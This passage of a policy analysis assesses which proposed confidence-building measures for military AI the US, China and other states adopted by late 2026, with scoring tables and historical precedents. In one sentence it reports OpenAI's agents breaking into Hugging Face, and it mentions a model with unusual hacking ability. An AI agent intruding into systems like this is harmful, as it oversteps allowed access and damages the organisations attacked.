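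The report arguably builds confidence, whatever the legislators intended. The analyst learns that the model exists, that a private company built it and that the company is trying to contain it. If the model later gets into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing has a reason to consider an accident before it assumes an attack. The report may be more credible than a diplomatic statement, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, whereas a foreign ministry that misleads its rivals faces no court. The fine is small for a company of this size, but its customers and investors would also resent being deceived. Writing a report for foreign officials doesn't guarantee that they will read it, since many neglect the biological weapons returns that other governments write for them.

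The analyst still doesn't know whether American intelligence has the same model without the restrictions, which is what matters most to the Chinese military. The company may redact its report to protect national security, and the law does not require the federal government to disclose anything. Without that information, the report could just as easily alarm Beijing as reassure it, and the analyst has no official to ask for an explanation. China also can't rely on the law to last. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and neither he nor California needs to consult Beijing before changing the rules.

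The disagreement is partly about whether a measure counts as a CBM because of its purpose or its effect. The Californian law was meant to protect the public, so it is not a CBM by purpose. It might be one by effect, but only if foreign officials read the reports and find them reassuring, and nobody has shown that they do.

Effect alone is too loose a test for a CBM, because any informative newspaper article would pass if a foreign official read it. The law adopts the content of the system card proposal but omits the part that concerns other states. Washington could turn the report into a CBM without new legislation by sending it to Beijing, confirming that the government stands behind it and naming someone to answer questions.

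### Encounters between autonomous vehicles

In the CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that their "international autonomous incidents agreement" include rules of the road, notices about deployments in disputed areas, and a way for armed forces to consult each other, possibly by hotline.

Horowitz and Scharre drew a parallel with maritime prize law, which European states developed to govern encounters between warships, privateers and merchant vessels. Captains out of contact with their governments needed rules they could apply alone, much as an autonomous ship does. They preferred rules that a state would harm its own interests by breaking. An army that shoots prisoners, for example, gives enemy soldiers a reason not to surrender. But a new weapon can undermine such rules, as submarines undermined prize law in the First World War. Submarines could not surface to stop and search a ship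 without exposing themselves to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

The Political Declaration and the General Assembly's two resolutions on military AI contain no such agreement, and it is not among the four kinds of CBM in the 2026 REAIM text. These are the most prominent official documents, but they would not necessarily show what navies discuss in private. It is unclear whether any government has formally proposed rules for encounters involving autonomous systems.

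CBMs for military AI drew some early interest in China. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for CBMs between China and the United States that would extend to military AI, and cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. The article was not an official offer.

Older rules provide a partial substitute. The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to all vessels on the high seas, and a navy can program an autonomous ship to follow their rules on giving way. The regulations also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", so it is debatable whether cameras and microphones are enough. In 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It sets out how commanders should signal to each other and which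 provocations they should avoid, such as aiming weapons. Software could follow some of this, but the code was written for encounters in which there is a person to communicate with.

The legal status of the vehicles is also uncertain. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, and a crewless vessel may not meet that definition. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea as the USNS *Bowditch* was about to recover it. The Pentagon said the drone had sovereign immunity, while China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping. China returned it five days later. The two governments managed the dispute through diplomacy, without a specific rule on drones.

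The International Maritime Organization has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships, beginning with a voluntary version. The code would help a tanker and an autonomous freighter pass each other safely, but the organisation's safety rules generally exclude warships.

### Markings and military testing standards

Markings are missing from the same official texts. Ships already carry lights to show that they are fishing or cannot manoeuvre freely, but the collision regulations have no signal for autonomy. A closer precedent comes from road traffic, where Mercedes-Benz obtained permission from California and Nevada in 2023 to fit turquoise lights that come on when a car is driving itself. Other drivers benefit from knowing this and the manufacturer has little reason to lie, but a navy might have good reason to make a crewless boat look crewed, or the reverse.

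A marking could mislead even if the navy using it were honest. A vehicle may switch between several modes during one patrol, and operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a signal that a rival trusts but misreads could be as dangerous as no signal. Any useful marking scheme would first need a shared vocabulary for degrees of autonomy.

Common standards for testing military AI have made more progress, though mostly among allies. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and hoped to finish it that year. Until their meetings stopped, the working groups under the Political Declaration were also supposed to compare testing methods.

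The CNAS paper also included a more modest proposal for scientists from rival countries to work together on civilian AI safety, as Americans and Soviets did on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission of 1975.

The institutes' July 2026 guidance is the nearest current equivalent. It covers civilian models, though some of its advice on comparable tests would apply equally to military ones. China had no part in writing it, although Chinese specialists can read it.

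## How many proposals were adopted, by which way of counting?

By late November 2026, governments had adopted ten, four or one of the eleven measures on the baseline list, depending on what counts as adoption. Groups of states had put ten, at least in part, into official texts. The United States and China had both accepted four in words, but were carrying out only one, official dialogue, in a diluted form. The remaining measure, rules and markings for encounters between autonomous vehicles, had not been adopted by any of these definitions.

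### Scores for the eleven measures

The scores compare each proposal with its closest official match, such as the Lima statement for nuclear launch decisions or the US–China incident channel for hotlines. They leave out the influence test, because a government can adopt a measure without having heard of the proposal.

| Measure | Content | Participation | Commitment | Operation | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
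| 1. Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Met: covers the launch decision | Partly met: four of nine states in shared statements | Partly met: affirms a need | Unknown: outsiders cannot check | Partly met: US policy survived, joint statement neglected |
| 2. Crisis hotlines | Partly met: "incident" undefined | Met: US and China | Partly met: promise to set one up | Not met: no sign of a working line | Unknown: agreed in September 2026 |
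| 3. Incident sharing | Partly met: reports go to each government's own officials | Partly met: mainly EU and California | Met: binding on companies | Unknown: little public evidence | Unknown: rules too new |
| 4. Published national policies | Met: principles and strategies online | Partly met: clearest for US and allies | Partly met: "appropriate" information only | Met: anyone can read them | Met: Pentagon directive dates from 2012 |
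| 5. Shared testing standards | Partly met: civilian models | Partly met: China outside the network | Partly met: guidance, no agreed pass mark | Partly met: joint tests, none of weapons | Partly met: network survived, Declaration talks did not |
| 6. Encounter rules and markings | Not met: absent from main texts | Not met: no known members | Not met: no promise | Not met: nothing to carry out | Not met: nothing to preserve |
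| 7. Official and expert dialogue | Partly met: economic officials lead | Met: US and China | Partly met: one further session promised | Met: session in September 2026 | Partly met: lapsed after 2024, then revived |
| 8. System cards | Partly met: defence systems exempt | Partly met: EU and California | Met: legal duty | Met: developers publish them | Unknown: first duties date from 2025 |
| 9. Provenance and watermarks | Partly met: omits states' own output | Partly met: China and EU | Met: legal duty | Partly met: in force, compliance unclear | Unknown: first duties date from 2025 |
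| 10. Joint red teaming and tabletop exercises | Met: both kinds held | Partly met: none between US and China | Met: voluntary, as proposed | Met: three joint tests | Partly met: later tests lacked the US |
| 11. Shared datasets and evaluations | Partly met: methods more than dangerous questions | Partly met: mostly friendly governments | Not met: no pledge to share | Partly met: common tasks in joint tests | Partly met: no fourth test reported |

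No measure meets all five tests. Of the 55 scores, 14 are "met", 28 "partly met", 7 "not met" and 6 "unknown". Published policies and joint exercises do best, meeting three tests each. Governments can publish policies and hold exercises without an agreement with a rival, and many had published policies before the catalogs appeared.

Some scores depend on which description of an agreement is used. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the Lima accord as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The sentence the White House published covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Anyone who scored the newspaper's version would conclude that Biden and Xi went further than Horowitz and Scharre proposed.

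Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit raises a similar problem. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, he said in one interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first phrase would cover choosing a route for a supply truck, while the second might not cover a single drone strike. In the Chinese readout in Global Times, Xi calls more generally for human control of AI. Without an agreed text, these remarks do not change any score.

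The nuclear measure fails the participation test because Russia has not joined it. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met as a group for the first time in Shenzhen on 19 November, but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to an NPR report published by WGCU. A joint statement on launch decisions at that meeting would have added Russia, the most important missing state.

### Three rules and their totals

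| Rule | A measure counts if | Measures that count | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Any group of states repeats it, at least in part, in an official text | All except encounter rules and markings | 10 |
| Middle | The United States and China both accept it in words | Nuclear launch decisions, hotlines, incident sharing, dialogue | 4 |
| Strict | The United States and China are both doing it | Dialogue | 1 |

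Under the lenient rule, a text counts regardless of how firm it is or who supports it. Hotlines would count even without the US–China channel, because the endorsers of the 2026 REAIM text agreed to consider crisis-communication arrangements. EU laws qualify because 27 states share them. The rule still excludes some AI diplomacy. The Russian draft that a UN committee approved in November 2026 calls for wider access to AI, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). As summarised there, the draft contains none of the eleven measures.

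Under the middle rule, the evidence is strongest for dialogue and the incident channel, because both governments published nearly identical texts. It is weaker for nuclear launch decisions, where China's consent is inferred. If the rule required a published statement from Beijing, that measure would be excluded and the count would be three.

Two other measures fall just short of counting as adopted. Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but China has not published a matching statement. Both governments endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, which invites states to develop national policies on military AI. Their endorsement would have amounted to accepting the baseline proposal if the text had also asked states to publish those policies.

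The strict total depends on the September talks, since the outcome of the session planned for November is unclear. Human control of nuclear launches doesn't count under this rule because outsiders cannot confirm it. Both governments may well be doing what they affirmed, and someone who accepts their statements would count two measures.

### Did the researchers cause any of this?

No public document shows that the catalogs caused any of the ten official measures. Some of the measures predate the catalogs, and others have sources in older government documents or domestic politics.

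The hotline is the proposal whose timing most suggests that the catalog influenced governments. Shoker and colleagues published the catalog in August 2023. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside three months later, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the newspaper did not report that either side had read the catalog, and the idea could have come from the familiar Cold War hotline.

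According to the newspaper, American officials were already exploring an emergency channel by May, an effort they attributed to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. OpenAI's agents did not break into Hugging Face until July, so the break-in may have hastened the 2026 agreement but cannot have prompted the first discussions.

The count of proposals that influenced policy is therefore zero if influence must be proven. The researchers may still have had an effect. Officials seldom record which papers they read, and Horowitz worked in the Pentagon while the United States was negotiating the Political Declaration.

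### How easily the totals change

The eleven measures result from choices about what to merge and what to leave out, and other reasonable choices give different totals:

| Variation | Measures on the list | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, late November 2026 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Merge hotlines with incident sharing | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Split rules from markings, and red teaming from tabletop exercises | 13 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
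| Drop the four measures mainly for AI developers | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Exclude domestic and EU laws | 11 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Count only dialogue between armed forces about AI | 11 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Stop at December 2024 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Stop at August 2026 | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Hotlines and incident sharing both depend on the same sentence of the September agreement, so merging them lowers the middle total by one. There is a case for counting them separately. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A government would report its own accident through incident sharing but would need a hotline to ask whether its rival had ordered an attack.

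Excluding the four measures meant mainly for developers changes the middle result most. The United States and China have not jointly accepted any of the four, so excluding those measures raises the share from 36% to 57%. The two countries have therefore jointly accepted a minority of the full list but a majority of the measures meant mainly for governments.

Excluding domestic and EU laws removes only provenance from the lenient total. Even that removal is debatable, because the G7 asked developers in its voluntary code of conduct of October 2023 to use watermarks or similar techniques where feasible. Counting more domestic rules could raise the strict total. California requires AI developers to report some accidents, and China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents. These rules could count as incident reporting by the United States and China, although neither requires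 officials to inform the other country.

The strict total falls to zero if the dialogue must be between armed forces. American and Chinese officers talk regularly. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 under a 1998 maritime safety agreement and reviewed how each side had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Reports of these meetings do not mention AI. If the officers added autonomous vessels to their agenda, they could turn an existing forum into a military dialogue on AI and perhaps begin work on encounter rules.

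The cut-off date matters because the strict rule requires a session within the previous year. The Geneva talks of May 2024 met that requirement in December 2024 but not in August 2026. The September talks then restored the strict total to one. The middle total doubled between August and December 2026 because of the incident channel. The count could soon change again, as Trump and Xi expected to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

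In contrast, the lenient total was already nine at the end of 2024, so most of the official texts that at least partly match the proposals predate the 2025 and 2026 disputes over the UN resolutions and the REAIM summit.

The focus on two countries can also be challenged. Horowitz and Kahn urged middle powers to develop CBMs for military AI whether or not the United States and China take part, because other states also need rules and practical help. If the middle rule were widened to any pair of rivals, the total would rise to six, because Greece and Turkey both endorsed the 2026 REAIM text, which covers published policies and tabletop exercises. That count is reasonable for the Aegean, but it is little help in judging the danger of an incident between American and Chinese forces.

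Three conclusions hold under every way of counting. Groups of states have put at least four-fifths of the measures into some official text. The two leading AI powers are carrying out at most one or two of them in a way that others can observe. Neither rules nor markings for autonomous vehicles count as adopted. The share of measures that the two powers have accepted in words varies with the way of counting, from 18% to 57%.

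### Do weak commitments grow into stronger ones?

A low count under the strict definition would matter less if vague agreements usually led to firmer ones. The best precedent is Europe's military confidence-building measures. At Helsinki in 1975, states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, and each host could decide whether to invite observers. In Stockholm in 1986, the same 35 states lowered the threshold to 13,000 and accepted a limited number of inspections that they could not refuse. The Vienna Document later limited how often they could hold the largest exercises.

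This took years, and the Helsinki text was not the only cause. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them. He could build on the Helsinki text, but it had been in force for a decade without leading to inspections.

Repeating other non-binding commitments has changed little. In October 2026 a UN committee approved a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, for the 33rd year in a row according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It received 150 votes. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Despite the annual majorities, the nuclear-armed states have not supported the resolution or carried it out.

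Even texts adopted by consensus can fall out of use. The UN Disarmament Commission adopted guidelines by consensus on regional disarmament in 1993 and on conventional arms control in 1999, followed by recommendations on practical CBMs in 2017. PTI's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an Indian delegate complained that a resolution from Pakistan and Belarus would make the commission "start from scratch" on this subject. India had another reason to object, since the resolution welcomed arms control proposals for South Asia, but the dates support its complaint about repetition.

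The AI record is short, and support has not moved with the wording in any consistent way:

| Earlier text | Later text | Change in wording | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, February 2023 | Revised version, November 2023 | Weaker on nuclear weapons and publication | United States alone, then 58 states by the end of 2024 |
| REAIM text, 2024 | REAIM text, 2026 | More specific on CBMs, silent on nuclear weapons | 61 states, then 45; United States absent |
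| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Second resolution, 2025 | Firmer: ordered a meeting | 159 votes, then 167; United States switched to no |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Next resolution, 2025 | Weaker: ordered no further meeting | United States switched to no |
| US–China agreement to hold talks, 2023 | Agreement on an incident channel, 2026 | Firmer: promised a channel | Both governments took part |

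The change of administration explains the three American reversals better than the strength of the texts does. Downs and his co-authors argue that states avoid deeper commitments, and part of the record is consistent with this. The Political Declaration gained supporters when negotiators weakened it, and REAIM lost supporters when its text became more specific. But the United States also turned against the resolution on autonomous weapons, although that resolution had become weaker.

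In AI diplomacy, one general promise did clearly grow into a working body, in about a year and a half. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that called for a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly settled the panel's terms without a vote in August 2025, according to Bruun and colleagues, and approved its 40 members in February 2026. AP (2026) reported that 117 states voted for the members and that the United States and Paraguay voted against, with an American diplomat calling the panel "a significant overreach". However, the panel covers only civilian AI, and a majority of states could create it without American support, whereas a hotline to Washington would need American agreement.

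The US–China channel is a less certain case. Jake Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He told the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem interested until a new model, Mythos, caused alarm in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Lima statement may have made the new agreement easier to reach, but it did not keep the talks going, and the alarm over Mythos did more to revive them.

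Weak texts could also do harm if governments used them as a reason to refuse stronger ones. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons provide some evidence of this. Bruun and colleagues found that states had become cautious in other forums while they waited for the Geneva group to finish its three-year mandate in 2026. In November 2026, the parties set 2028 as the new target for an accord, which gives those governments a reason to wait two more years. Nearly 100 nations had pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

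Yet waiting is not quite the same as replacing a strong text with a weak one. To show replacement, we would need evidence that a government was ready to accept the stronger text but settled for the weaker, and the three military powers that opposed binding rules show no sign of having been ready. The long debate has also helped other governments form opinions. In 2024, 73 states sent the UN secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons, but only 31 sent views a year later on military AI, a newer subject at the UN. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons.

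The evidence does not support a general rule about whether weak commitments grow stronger. They have done so when a powerful government changed its mind or an alarming event made a measure more attractive, and have stayed unchanged for decades when neither happened. Progress on the REAIM text may also depend on such a change. RSIS reported that the 2026 summit ended with no sign of another summit, and suggested that any future one should focus on putting commitments into practice instead of writing a fourth document.

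### Could one hotline outweigh ten declarations?

The totals give every measure the same weight, so a critic could accept each score and still reject the totals. A label on an AI-generated video counts as much as a promise not to automate nuclear war. Governments that opened a hotline and ignored the other ten measures would score one out of eleven. If that hotline prevented a war, they would have chosen well, because it would be worth more than any number of published principles.

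The score can depend heavily on how the measures are weighted. If a hotline counts for w points and the other ten measures for one point each, the full list is worth w + 10. Under the strict rule, the United States and China now earn one point, for dialogue. If their incident channel began to work, they would earn w + 1. Their score would then rise from 9% to 18% with equal weights (w = 1), or from 5% to 55% with w = 10.

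Nobody knows the right value of w. Estimating it would take evidence of crises that better communication prevented, and such evidence is scarce. The value also depends on how people behave under pressure, because channels of this kind may close just when the danger rises. In 2023 Beijing refused to take the American defence secretary's call, which made that line useless in the balloon crisis. The maritime safety talks between the two armed forces stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

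The measures also depend on one another, so weighting them separately is misleading. Paul Triolo pointed out that a working hotline needs domestic incident reporting and an agreed threshold for warnings. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that the September talks were short of time and that the two sides planned to discuss specific issues in November. The commentary listed what they might settle: which failures count as major risks, how soon a government must report them, what information it must share and what happens if it does not. These issues fall under dialogue and incident sharing, two other measures on the list.

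Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argued that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an AI crisis arrives. If they are right, part of a hotline's value comes from meetings that look unimportant in a count of adopted proposals.

Weighting the proposals equally is still defensible for testing the claim that governments ignored most of them, because that claim is about how many they took up and can be tested without deciding which proposal would save the most lives. For a government choosing what to do next, however, the missing test call matters more than another endorsement.
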